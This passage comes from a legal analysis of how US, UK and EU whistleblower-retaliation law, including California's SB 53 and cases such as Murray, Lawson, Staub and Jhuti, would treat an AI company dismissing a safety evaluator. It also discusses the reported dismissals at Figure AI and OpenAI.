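Lawson also often missed his monthly sales targets, his scores in store visits had fallen sharply, and the company had put him on an improvement plan. The supervisor he had complained about still managed him and attended the store visits where he was scored. When Lawson missed the plan's goals, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing him. A federal trial judge ruled against Lawson without a trial because he could not show that the company's explanation was a pretext.

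Under section 1102.6 he did not have to. Kruger explained that *McDonnell Douglas* suits cases in which the employer had a single true reason and the court must identify it. An employee can meet the contributing-factor test even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed. The company objected that too many meritless claims would go to trial. The court replied that an employer with strong enough evidence can still win before trial on the same-decision defence, and that a company that thinks the test too lenient should ask the legislature to change it.

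The California Legislature repeated section 1102.6 almost word for word in SB 53. A covered employee must first prove that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The frontier developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her "for legitimate, independent reasons". The word "independent" does not appear in the Sarbanes-Oxley defence. It may exclude reasons that grew out of the disclosure itself, such as a manager's annoyance at the extra work it caused.

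SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask for a temporary injunction, which might keep her in her job while the case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from using their rights. The injunction cannot stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct. If the company says the late reports are unrelated, the judge may have to form a view on the central dispute within weeks.

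### The gap in S. 1792

As introduced, S. 1792 would also apply AIR21's burdens of proof, but only to complaints filed with the Department of Labor. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee could sue in federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The bill provides for a jury and sets time limits for those lawsuits, but it does not specify a burden of proof.

A company could argue that the omission was deliberate. The bill forbids dismissal "because of" a disclosure, and in *Nassar* the Supreme Court read similar words as requiring a but-for cause. The employee would answer that Congress cannot have meant to raise her burden of proof just because the department was slow. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill as following the standard procedures of Sarbanes-Oxley and similar laws, which suggests the bill's supporters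 expect the same burdens of proof to apply in court.

The employee's reading fits the bill as a whole better, but she could not count on every court adopting it. Radiall (2026) pointed out in a Supreme Court filing that appeals courts already disagree about whether retaliation claims under the federal family-leave law require but-for causation. Congress could remove the doubt by copying one sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley.

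### *Murray* and retaliatory intent

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and regulations required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a very strong review, then recommended that UBS remove him or transfer him to the trading desk, where he would not have to certify anything. The desk declined to take him, and UBS dismissed him in February. UBS said difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London had forced it to cut jobs. A jury found for Murray under Sarbanes-Oxley.

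The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, overturned the verdict because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, taking the phrase to mean something like hostility. An employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone because of a disclosure, even if it bears no grudge and sincerely believes the employee would be happier in a job without reporting duties. An AI company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that it dismissed the evaluator because she would be happier at a laboratory that released models more slowly.

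Justice Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that employees must still prove that the disclosure was a reason for the employer's decision, though not necessarily the only or even a principal one, according to Barrett & Farahany's *High Court Sides With Whistleblower Against UBS*. This helps to reconcile *Murray* with *Lawson*, in which the California court said that section 1102.6 does require retaliatory intent. The court seems to have meant that the employer must have acted partly because of the disclosure, which Murray also had to prove.

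UBS warned that innocent employers would be liable if employees did not have to prove hostility. It gave the example of an employee whose whistleblowing drives away a client. The Court answered that the same-decision defence protects such employers, according to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). The defence compares the whistleblower with "an otherwise identical employee" who made no disclosure. If a customer had cancelled a contract after hearing of the evaluator's message, the company could try to show that it would have dismissed any evaluator who lost it that customer. The Court accepted that the test protects employers less than some other tests do, and said that Congress had used it where public health or safety may depend on whistleblowers coming forward, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *SCOTUS Makes It Harder for Employers to Defend Against Whistleblower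 Retaliation Claims*.

### What counts as contributing

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three Second Circuit judges set Murray's verdict aside again because the jury instruction was too broad. The trial judge had told the jury that his whistleblowing was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. "Tended to" might have let jurors find against UBS because whistleblowing tends to get people dismissed, whether or not it contributed to Murray's dismissal. "In any way" might have let them count effects that did not make his dismissal more likely. For example, a disclosure may lead a company to ask a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses the whistleblower, but may play no part in the decision to dismiss.

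The jury had also rejected UBS's same-decision defence, and Murray argued that this made the wording irrelevant. The majority disagreed because jurors could doubt that UBS would, with high probability, have cut his job anyway and still not believe that his whistleblowing probably contributed. The trial judge had called the case one of the closest the court had seen.

Judge Pérez dissented, saying that no reasonable juror would have misunderstood six words in a charge of more than 5,700. Both sides had argued about whether UBS dismissed Murray because of his whistleblowing, and nobody had offered evidence about whistleblowers in general. She agreed with the majority that a contributing factor must make the dismissal at least slightly more likely, so the judges disagreed mainly about how jurors would read the instruction, and there the dissent is more convincing. But the majority's example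 about the lawyer is a sensible limit, because otherwise an AI company that had lawyers review every dismissal of a safety researcher would create evidence against itself.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills. On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined Murray's request to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the narrower definition stands in the Second Circuit. Murray had cited rulings from ten other federal appeals courts that used the broader wording, and the California Supreme Court quoted that wording in *Lawson*. A jury in San Francisco may therefore hear a broader definition than one in Manhattan.

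### The EU's presumption of retaliation

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an employee must show that she made a report covered by the directive and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, but she does not have to prove that the report caused it. Article 21 requires the court to presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". An employer could presumably rebut that presumption by showing that nobody involved in the decision knew of the report.

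The directive is less clear about an employer with two reasons for a dismissal. Late reports might count as duly justified grounds even if the message also played a part. But the directive's preamble says the employer should show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the whistleblowing, and on that reading the evaluator would win if the message contributed at all. The directive also does not say how convincing the employer's proof must be, so national law has to set the standard.

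### The *Carr* factors

The same-decision defence requires a court to decide what an employer would have done in circumstances that never arose. For US federal employees, judges use three factors from *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), in which a federal appeals court upheld the removal of an administrative law judge:

- how strong the employer's evidence for the dismissal was;
- whether the officials involved in the decision had a motive to retaliate, and how strong it was;
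- whether the employer took similar action against comparable employees who were not whistleblowers.

Judges weigh the three factors together rather than counting how many favour the employer, and strong evidence of serious misconduct can outweigh an obvious motive. In *Whitmore v. Department of Labor* (2012), the same appeals court warned that an agency withholds relevant evidence about comparable employees at its own risk. The court added that officials can have a motive to retaliate even when the disclosure does not accuse them personally, because criticism of an organisation reflects on the people who run it.

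*Carr* does not bind a court hearing a claim against a private AI company, but the same evidence would be relevant there. The company has weak evidence for dismissing the evaluator, who had three short delays and no formal warning. The manager had a motive to retaliate if the evaluator's message threatened a launch the manager was responsible for. The last factor depends on how the company treated other evaluators who delivered late. Its defence almost certainly fails if it kept them all, but becomes plausible if it dismissed two who had never objected to anything.

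### The evaluator under each test

In all three versions of the case below, the message had a real influence on the manager, but the late reports had more. The versions differ in what a court concludes would have happened if she had not sent the message.

| Test | She would have received only a warning | The manager would probably have dismissed her anyway | It is highly probable that the manager would have dismissed her anyway |
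|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| British principal reason | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| British material influence, if the manager had demoted her instead | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Contributing factor with same-decision defence | Wins | Wins | Loses |
| EU presumption | Probably wins | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The British result is less harsh than it looks, because with enough service the evaluator could also claim ordinary unfair dismissal. A tribunal might well find it unreasonable to dismiss someone for three short delays without a formal warning. She would then win because the company had treated her unfairly, without the tribunal finding that it had punished her for the message. Under the material-influence test, she would win in the last column too, but her compensation might be small if the manager would have demoted her anyway.

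American outcomes differ only in the middle column, where the evidence favours the company but isn't conclusive. On that evidence, the evaluator would win in California if SB 53 covered her message. With the same message and late reports, she would lose in New York if the court required but-for causation under section 740.

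## Vague or changing reasons, and whose reasons count

To apply any of these tests, a court has to work out why the manager dismissed the evaluator. The manager wrote "loss of trust" in the letter and mentioned the late reports only afterwards. An employer's explanation can be defective in four ways:

- It may be too vague to test. "Loss of trust" names no act, so the evaluator has nothing to disprove.
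- It may change. The manager writes "loss of trust", tells the state unemployment office that the team was shrinking, and tells a court about late reports.
- The record may contradict it. The manager complains of months of careless work, having praised that work in writing during the same months.
- It may be sincere but wrong. The manager believes that she leaked test results, when somebody else did.

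Vague, changing or contradictory reasons for a dismissal can be evidence of pretext. If the manager sincerely believed a reason that turned out to be mistaken, that usually helps the company, because the manager was not hiding another motive.

### Vague and subjective reasons

At the second step of *McDonnell Douglas*, an employer must give a reason that the claimant can answer. The US State Department failed to do so in *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019). Richard Figueroa, a Foreign Service officer, said the department had passed him over for promotion because he is Hispanic. The department replied that its selection boards had judged the candidates against set criteria and ranked others higher. It offered no evidence of how any board had applied those criteria to Figueroa.

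The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was not enough. An employer that relies on subjective criteria has to explain, clearly and fairly specifically, how it applied them to the person suing. Otherwise that person must guess the reason before trying to disprove it.

An employer may rely on a subjective reason if it gives a "clear and reasonably specific factual basis" for it. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, applied this rule in *Chapman v. AI Transport* (2000), a case about an insurance business, not artificial intelligence. A 61-year-old applicant said the company had rejected him because of his age. The company said he had changed jobs too often and interviewed badly. The court accepted the poor interview as a lawful reason because the interviewers could say what had been wrong with it. The court also gave the example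 of an employer who disliked an applicant's appearance. Saying only that might not be enough, but explaining that "his fingernails were dirty" would be.

Both rulings concern the evidence an employer brings to court. An at-will employer can send a vague, two-line dismissal letter and have witnesses supply the facts a year later. The vague letter still matters, because a manager who gave no specific reasons at the time can choose them after reading the employee's claim. A record of the decision, written before the dismissal, would prevent this.

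Three phrases that AI companies might use for dismissing a dissenter fare differently under these rules:

| Stated reason | Facts that would support it | Facts that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| "Loss of trust" | A dated lie, leak or broken instruction that the manager knew of before deciding | The manager can point only to a feeling, or to the safety message itself |
| "Poor fit" | Particular clashes with colleagues, or work that she repeatedly would not do | The "fit" in question is willingness to accept launches without objecting |
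| "Change in business direction" | Plans from before the disclosure that removed or reshaped her job | The company hires someone else to do the same work |

"Loss of trust" is the phrase most likely to meet the *Chapman* standard and still leave open whether the dismissal was retaliation. Suppose the manager testifies, "I stopped trusting her when she wrote to the head of research without telling me." That reason is clear and specific, but if the law protects the message, the testimony may also be an admission of retaliation. The manager would have to show that the breach of trust was something other than the disclosure. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" when it dismissed its three safety researchers in autumn 2026, but tied the phrase to the handling of information, which is easier to check.

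British courts will separate a disclosure from how the employee made it. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank's head of financial audit had warned that a standard legal agreement left the bank exposed. She argued about it with the head of legal, who felt Kong had attacked her professional competence and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank then dismissed Kong. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's finding that the managers had acted because of how she treated colleagues, not because of her warning, so her whistleblowing claim over the dismissal failed. She won a separate claim for ordinary unfair dismissal.

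The distinction between a warning and the way it was delivered is sound in principle, since a correct warning does not entitle anyone to abuse a colleague, but employers can easily exploit it. Telling a research team that its tests are inadequate will usually sound like criticism of the people who designed them, and a manager can nearly always find someone whom the evaluator upset. A tribunal should therefore ask what the evaluator said beyond the criticism that the warning required.

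What "poor fit" means also depends on what the company values. In *Abrams v. Department of Public Safety* (2014), a Black detective in Connecticut sought a place in a major-crimes unit, and his superiors called white candidates a "better fit". The Second Circuit held that a jury could decide whether the phrase was about race. At a company that values speed and optimism, an employee who keeps asking for more tests is almost by definition a poor fit, so a manager could sincerely use the phrase to describe safety dissent.

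A company that cites a "change in business direction" is giving a reason about itself rather than the employee, so outsiders can check more of it. A real change normally leaves records such as budgets, hiring plans and new job descriptions. But even a real change does not explain why the company dismissed this employee when it could have given her other work.

### Reasons that change

American courts treat a changed explanation as evidence of pretext because the employer knew its reason when it acted and should not need to look for another. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a case about the retailer's refusal to hire an applicant, the Fourth Circuit said that offering different justifications at different times is in itself evidence of pretext.

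The explanations have to conflict, though. In *Tidwell v. Carter Products* (1998), an employer told an older employee it was cutting jobs, and later said his performance had been poor. The Eleventh Circuit saw no necessary contradiction, because a company that has to cut jobs may well start with the people it rates lowest. Performance was at most an additional reason the company had not mentioned. In *Nidds v. Schindler Elevator* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, likewise refused to call reasons "shifting" when they were compatible.

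A court can therefore ask whether one decision could have had both reasons. It could if the evaluator's manager first says that the team had to shrink and later says that she was its slowest member. But if the manager first tells her that her work was excellent and her job is being cut, and then tells a court that she was dismissed for leaking, one of the statements was false. "Loss of trust" followed by "three late reports" is less clear, because lateness can reduce trust, but most managers would have cited the lateness itself.

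It also matters who gave each explanation and what they knew. A personnel officer may have told the unemployment office "restructuring" because the form offered few choices. A press officer may not have spoken to the person who made the decision. Managers also soften reasons out of kindness or fear of an argument, and lawyers later insist on the true one. A changed reason is much stronger evidence of retaliation when the person who made the decision gave both versions in circumstances that called for accuracy, such as a reply to a regulator and then sworn testimony. It is stronger still if the new reason appeared only after the old one had failed.

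### Reasons that the record contradicts

In *Fuentes v. Perskie* (1994), a federal appeals court said that a claimant can attack an employer's reason by showing "weaknesses, implausibilities, inconsistencies, incoherencies, or contradictions" in it. These flaws must be serious enough for a reasonable person to disbelieve that the employer acted for the reason it gave. It is not enough to show that the decision was unwise.

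The most common contradiction is a good performance review followed by a dismissal for poor performance. Reviews are imperfect evidence, because many managers inflate them to avoid an unpleasant conversation and an employee's work can decline after a good review. A review carries more weight when it is recent, when the person who wrote it also decided on the dismissal, and when it praises what the company later criticised. If the evaluator's manager wrote in May that her reports were "always on time", the company needs to explain why it dismissed her in July for lateness in March and April.

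Contradictions can also weaken the employee's account. If she says she warned of a danger for months, but her messages from those months call the tests satisfactory, a court may doubt that she raised the concern when she says she did.

### *Gruendel v. Figure AI*

Figure AI gave one reason when it dismissed Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, and another after he sued. The Californian company builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Gruendel sued in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported.

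According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, an article about Gruendel's complaint, he had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and formally joined Figure in October 2024. He alleges that tests showed the Figure 02 robot could hit hard enough to fracture an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot punched a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee. He says he repeatedly raised such hazards with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg. He also alleges that the company removed one safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

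Gruendel says his access to Adcock shrank as he pressed these concerns. Their regular safety meetings went from weekly to quarterly, according to *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation* by McCormack Law Firm, which represents employees but has no part in the case. Adcock had asked early in 2025 what it would take to put robots in homes. Gruendel drew up a safety roadmap, and he says Adcock never answered his messages about it, according to 周 (2026) in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*. He had also presented a safety plan to two prospective investors. He alleges that Figure "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired after warning*.

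On 29 July 2025 a performance review praised Gruendel's "continued growth and impact", and he received a raise. Figure dismissed him 35 days later, on 2 September. By his account, the company cited a "change in business direction" only days after his most detailed written warnings. After he sued, a Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "terminated" him "for poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods" that Figure would discredit in court.

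Figure could argue, as Carter Products did, that both reasons were true: it had changed direction, and it did not think Gruendel was good enough for the new one. It could add that the person who dismissed him mentioned only the change of direction to spare his feelings. But Figure's move into homes had begun early in 2025, and Gruendel had been planning for it. A robot that works around children would also seem to need more safety engineering than one in a factory. The later reason, poor performance, fits the record worse than the earlier one, because it is hard to square with the raise and favourable review he received a few weeks before, while a company can change direction even when an employee is excellent.

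Figure's lawyers could also use Gruendel's own words to question how alarmed he was in the summer of 2025. On 30 June he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure's approach to product development "consistently prioritizes the highest risks". The post was about the robot's battery, so it does not directly contradict his warnings about the force of the robot's blows.

The following documents would help to separate the two accounts:

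- Messages among Adcock, Edelberg and the personnel staff from July and August 2025, showing who first proposed the dismissal and when. A proposal that predates the late-summer warnings would help Figure, although Gruendel says he had been raising hazards since he joined.
- Budgets and hiring plans showing what the change in direction was and whether it removed his job. An advertisement for a similar safety engineer that autumn would count against it.
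- Drafts of the July review, the approval of the raise, and any criticism of his work between then and 2 September.
- Notes for the dismissal meeting, which might show that managers discussed performance and agreed not to mention it.

Gruendel's claims include one under section 1102.5, according to the law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Even if Figure was unhappy with his performance, it might need the same-decision defence to defeat that claim. That defence is harder to prove when the employer's last written assessment praised the employee. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of his claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

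### The honest-belief rule

Suppose a security system records the evaluator's account sending restricted test results to an outside server. Her manager sees the alert and dismisses her the next morning. But she hadn't leaked anything. An automated test job running under her credentials had sent the files to a contractor the company had approved.

She may still lose under the honest-belief rule, because retaliation depends on the employer's motive, and a manager who sincerely thought she was a leaker did not dismiss her for her message. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company dismissed an employee who was on medical leave after knee surgery. Investigators had filmed her walking, driving and shopping, and the company concluded that she was faking without asking her doctor whether such activity was consistent with her recovery. The Seventh Circuit thought the company might have been careless,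 but it rejected the employee's discrimination claims because she had not shown that the company disbelieved its own accusation.

One objection to judging a dismissal by what the manager honestly believed is that it rewards careless inquiry. A manager who asks fewer questions is less likely to find facts that contradict an accusation. One who would be glad to lose a dissenter therefore has a reason to stop at the first accusation, and can then testify truthfully to having believed it.

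Some courts have met this objection by requiring a basis for the belief. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), the Sixth Circuit said that a sincere employer is protected only if it reasonably relied on particular facts that it had at the time. Its inquiry need not be perfect, but the decision has to be "reasonably informed and considered". The evaluator's manager had a particular fact, the alert, but did not ask her or the security team what had sent the files. A court could well find that a decision based on one alert was not a considered one.

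Other courts reach a similar result by treating a poor inquiry as evidence of motive. Solvay Chemicals fired Steven Smothers, a mechanic at its Wyoming mine, after 18 years, citing a safety violation and a quarrel with a colleague. He said the real reason was his medical leave. In *Smothers v. Solvay Chemicals* (2014), the Tenth Circuit let his claim go to trial, partly because the managers who decided to fire him had not properly heard his side of the quarrel. An employer that wants to know what happened will usually ask the person it accuses, so failing to ask suggests it may not have cared.

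British law treats the employer's belief and its investigation as separate questions. A manager's genuine belief in misconduct normally determines the reason for the dismissal. For ordinary unfair dismissal, the tribunal then applies *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978) and considers whether the employer had reasonable grounds for the belief and carried out a reasonable investigation. A careless but sincere employer can therefore defeat a whistleblowing claim but lose an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. This answers the objection better than broadening the definition of retaliation, but at-will employees have no unfair dismissal claim to bring.

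American labour law goes further when the supposed misconduct happened during the protected activity. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), an employer had dismissed two men who were recruiting for a union because it believed a false report that they were threatening to use dynamite. The US Supreme Court held that the employer's good faith was no defence, since workers would be afraid to organise if they could lose their jobs over a false report. The same reasoning would fit the case of an evaluator who raises a safety concern and is falsely accused of threatening to leak results while doing so. However, she could not rely on it, because courts have not generally extended it to whistleblower statutes.

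Honest belief also protects the employer less under the contributing-factor test. In *Frost v. BNSF Railway* (2019), the trial judge told the jury that the railway was not liable if it honestly believed that a worker had broken its safety rules. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the railway could have sincerely believed this and still dismissed him partly for reporting an injury, which federal law protected. SB 53 and section 1102.6 use much the same test, so in California the evaluator could accept that her manager believed the alert and argue that the message made the manager quicker to believe it, or less willing to forgive. The belief would still be relevant to the same-decision defence.

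### Deciders who did not know

In a large company, the person who signs a dismissal is often not the person who proposed it. A personnel director may rely on a manager's file and not know about the evaluator's message. The company can then deny that it knew of the disclosure.

A California appeals court held in *Reeves v. Safeway Stores* (2004), which is unrelated to Roger Reeves's case, that ignorance is a complete defence only if it extends to everyone in the company who contributed materially to the decision. For the evaluator, that could include her manager, the head of research, the director and the security analyst who searched her files.

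Some companies might deliberately leave a dismissal decision to someone who doesn't know about the disclosure and therefore can't hold it against the employee. But that person also has no reason to be suspicious of the manager's file. A personnel director who knew that the evaluator had just tried to delay the manager's launch would read a list of the evaluator's faults more sceptically.

### When a biased manager supplies the reason

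American lawyers call the innocent decision-maker a "cat's paw", after the fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist, and his immediate supervisor and her boss resented his absences for reserve duty. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. Some months later, her boss told the hospital's head of personnel that Staub had violated the warning by leaving his post. Staub denied this too.

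The head of personnel looked through Staub's file and dismissed him. Staub protested that his supervisor had invented the earlier accusation because of his military service, but the head of personnel, who was not herself hostile to reservists, did not ask the supervisor about it. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the award because the head of personnel had not relied only on the hostile supervisors when she decided to dismiss him.

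The US Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court. Under the law protecting reservists, an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by hostility to military service, does something intended to cause an adverse action, and that act is a proximate (reasonably direct) cause of the adverse action. The hospital argued that an independent investigation by the decision-maker should break the causal connection between the supervisor's bias and the adverse action. Justice Scalia replied that it does so only if the decision-maker acts for reasons unrelated to the biased report. If the decision-maker takes the report into account, the bias can still be a cause.

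Courts have applied *Staub* to other employment statutes, but how strong the causal link must be depends on the statute. The reservists' law requires only that military service was a motivating factor. Under a but-for test, the evaluator would have to prove that she would have kept her job if her manager had not interfered.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti joined the postal company on a trial period in 2013 and soon suspected that a colleague was giving customers discounts against the rules. She reported it to her line manager, who pressed her to withdraw the report. She did, because she feared for her job. He then set her performance targets she could not meet.

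Jhuti later went on sick leave, and Royal Mail appointed another manager, who had not worked with her, to decide whether to dismiss her. The line manager told this second manager that Jhuti had raised a concern and then accepted that she was mistaken. The second manager never met Jhuti and dismissed her for poor performance. The tribunal found that the second manager genuinely believed that Jhuti had performed poorly.

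A British tribunal normally looks only at the reason held by the person who decided to dismiss the employee. The UK Supreme Court unanimously made an exception for cases where someone senior to the employee wants her dismissed for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, which the decision-maker adopts in good faith. The hidden reason is then the reason for the dismissal. Lord Wilson expected such cases to be uncommon. In *Kong*, the Court of Appeal declined to extend the exception to the head of legal, who had complained about Kong but had not invented a reason that the decision-makers then adopted.

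The difference between the American and British rules would matter if the evaluator's manager told the truth selectively. Suppose the manager sends the personnel director a list of the evaluator's three late reports but leaves out that two of the delays had permission. Under *Staub*, liability depends on the manager's motive and intention, so the misleading list could make the company liable even though every item on it is accurate. *Jhuti* concerns invented reasons, and a tribunal might decide that the omission made this reason an invented one, but the evaluator could not be sure that it would.

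A false reason may also come from a colleague with no authority over the employee. The Supreme Court left open in *Staub* whether an employer is liable in that situation, and the Second Circuit addressed the question in *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016). Andrea Vasquez, an ambulance worker, alleged that a colleague sent her an obscene photograph and, when she complained, showed their employer doctored messages that made her look like the harasser. She offered to show the company her phone, but it refused and dismissed her the same day. The court allowed her claim to proceed because an employer can be liable if it negligently lets a colleague's retaliatory lie determine its decision. This closes much of the gap left by the honest-belief rule, since the company may have believed the colleague but could have discovered the lie by checking her phone.

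### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice-president of product policy. Sam Altman had announced an "adult mode" in October 2025 that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Beiermeister spoke out against it, according to TechSpot. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence.

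OpenAI cites sex discrimination against a male employee as its reason for firing Beiermeister and denies any link to her objections. She told the *Journal* that "the allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

Unlike in Gruendel's dispute, the reported reason here is a specific kind of misconduct against a particular person, and press accounts do not describe OpenAI changing it. The details of what she allegedly did are not public. A company has good reason to keep such details private for the sake of the person who complained, but it would have to supply them in court.

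Even if her denial is true, it may not be enough to show retaliation. Under the honest-belief rule, OpenAI would only have to show that the people who dismissed her believed the accusation, and in some courts that they had reasonable grounds. But even if she did treat a colleague unfairly, OpenAI might have only warned her if she had supported adult mode. A court could find retaliation on those facts if her objections were protected disclosures, which is doubtful.

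The outcome could also depend on whose reasons count. According to TechSpot, a male colleague accused her. If he complained sincerely and an investigator with no stake in adult mode recommended dismissal, executives' irritation with her would probably be irrelevant. But if an executive who wanted the launch had encouraged the complaint or pressed for the harshest penalty, *Staub* would apply even though someone else signed the dismissal letter.

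These documents would do the most to separate the explanations:

- The colleague's complaint, with its date and the events it describes. One that he made before anyone at OpenAI was discussing adult mode could hardly be a response to her opposition to it.
- Her objections to the launch, with dates and recipients, to establish which of the deciders knew of them.
- The investigator's file, showing whom the investigator interviewed, whether Beiermeister heard the details, and whether she had a chance to answer them.
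- Messages between the investigator and the executives responsible for adult mode.
- The recommendation that the final decider received, and any earlier draft that proposed a lighter penalty.

How OpenAI had punished other managers for similar conduct would also be relevant to its motive. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost no one could prove that her dismissal was retaliation, and the two accounts still conflict. OpenAI would hold most of the documents that could settle the matter. If it dismissed her for the reason it gave, it would benefit from letting an independent reviewer read them.

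## What the timing of a dismissal shows

The company dismissed the evaluator seven weeks after her message. Lawyers call a short interval like this temporal proximity. It is often the first evidence an employee has, because she knows both dates without seeing the company's files.

A short interval between a disclosure and a dismissal is evidence of retaliation because retaliatory dismissals tend to come soon after the disclosure, while dismissals for other reasons can come at any time. A manager's anger usually fades, and a manager who wants to keep an employee from going to a regulator has to act before she goes. The interval is weaker evidence if many unrelated dismissals would fall just as close to a disclosure by chance.

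### How short the interval must be

The leading American ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001). Breeden, who worked for the Nevada district, had complained that her supervisor read out and chuckled over a sexually explicit remark in a job applicant's file. She later filed discrimination charges and then, on 1 April 1997, a lawsuit. On 10 April an assistant superintendent told a union official that she was thinking of transferring Breeden. The transfer went ahead in May, and Breeden said it was punishment.

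The justices rejected her claim without a trial. They said an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the adverse action came "very close" to when the employer learned of her protected activity. They cited earlier rulings in which gaps of three and four months were too long. Breeden's transfer came 20 months after she filed her charges, and the Court said such a gap suggests, "by itself, no causality at all".

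The Court set no fixed limit. In a New York case quoted in Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025), the judges said that "very close" usually means less than three or four months, and they rejected a claim with a gap of about 13 months. In *Williams v. Tucson Unified School District*, the Ninth Circuit noted that it had previously found nine months too long. According to *Timing Isn't Everything*, an article in the SMU Law Review, some courts stopped accepting close timing alone, even for the employee's first showing, after the Supreme Court required but-for causation in *Nassar*.

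A dismissal long after a disclosure can still be retaliation. A manager may wait until a launch is over, or until the next round of reviews makes the dismissal look routine. But an employee dismissed a year after her disclosure needs other evidence to connect the two, such as a series of hostile acts in between.

### Dismissals that were already planned

Breeden also lost because the assistant superintendent had mentioned the transfer the day before the district received the lawsuit. The Court held that an employer does not have to suspend a step it was already planning, and that going ahead with something "previously contemplated, though not yet definitively determined" is no evidence of causation.

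The Sixth Circuit applied this rule to a dismissal in 2025, according to KJK's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Temporal Proximity Rule in Discrimination Cases* (2025). The employee, Welch, pointed to the short time between his injury reports and his dismissal. The court found that his employer had decided to dismiss him before learning of his new injury.

"Contemplated" is a vague word, though. A manager may consider dismissing five people in a year and dismiss only the one who objects to a launch. In that case the objection led to the dismissal, even though the manager had already considered it. A dated document that names the employee and the proposed step is much better evidence of a plan than the manager's later recollection.

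### Why timing rarely proves pretext

In the *McDonnell Douglas* sequence, a short interval between the concern and the dismissal can be enough for the employee's first showing. It is seldom enough at the third step, after the employer has given a reason, because it usually does not show that the reason is false. In *Arteaga v. Brink's* (2008), a California appeals court held that timing alone cannot establish pretext once the employer has offered evidence of a legitimate reason.

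Suppose the evaluator's manager dismissed her seven weeks after her message but one day after the security system reported a leak from her account. The timing supports the company's explanation better than hers. The timing helps her more if the stated reason is a long-standing problem. If the manager tolerated her late reports for six months and acted only after the message, the evaluator can ask what changed.

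A dismissal two days after a complaint does not support a retaliation claim if the law does not protect the complaint. Karl Wirth, a senior vice-president at the software company Salesforce, objected on 7 September 2022 to the planned announcement of a product that he thought was months from working in real time. Salesforce dismissed him two days later. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (2026) reports that the judge rejected his Sarbanes-Oxley claim because a warning that a product may be late is not necessarily a report of fraud.

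### California's 90-day presumption

California gives timing more weight than *Breeden* does. SB 497, *Protected employee conduct* (California Legislature, 2023), requires courts to presume in favour of the employee's claim if the employer took the adverse action within 90 days of the protected activity. The employer can rebut this presumption.

The rule is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers retaliation for disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. Section 98.6 does not mention the separate chapter that contains SB 53's whistleblower rules, so an employee who reported a catastrophic risk that did not involve breaking any law would have to rely on the section's more general wording about exercising "any rights afforded them".

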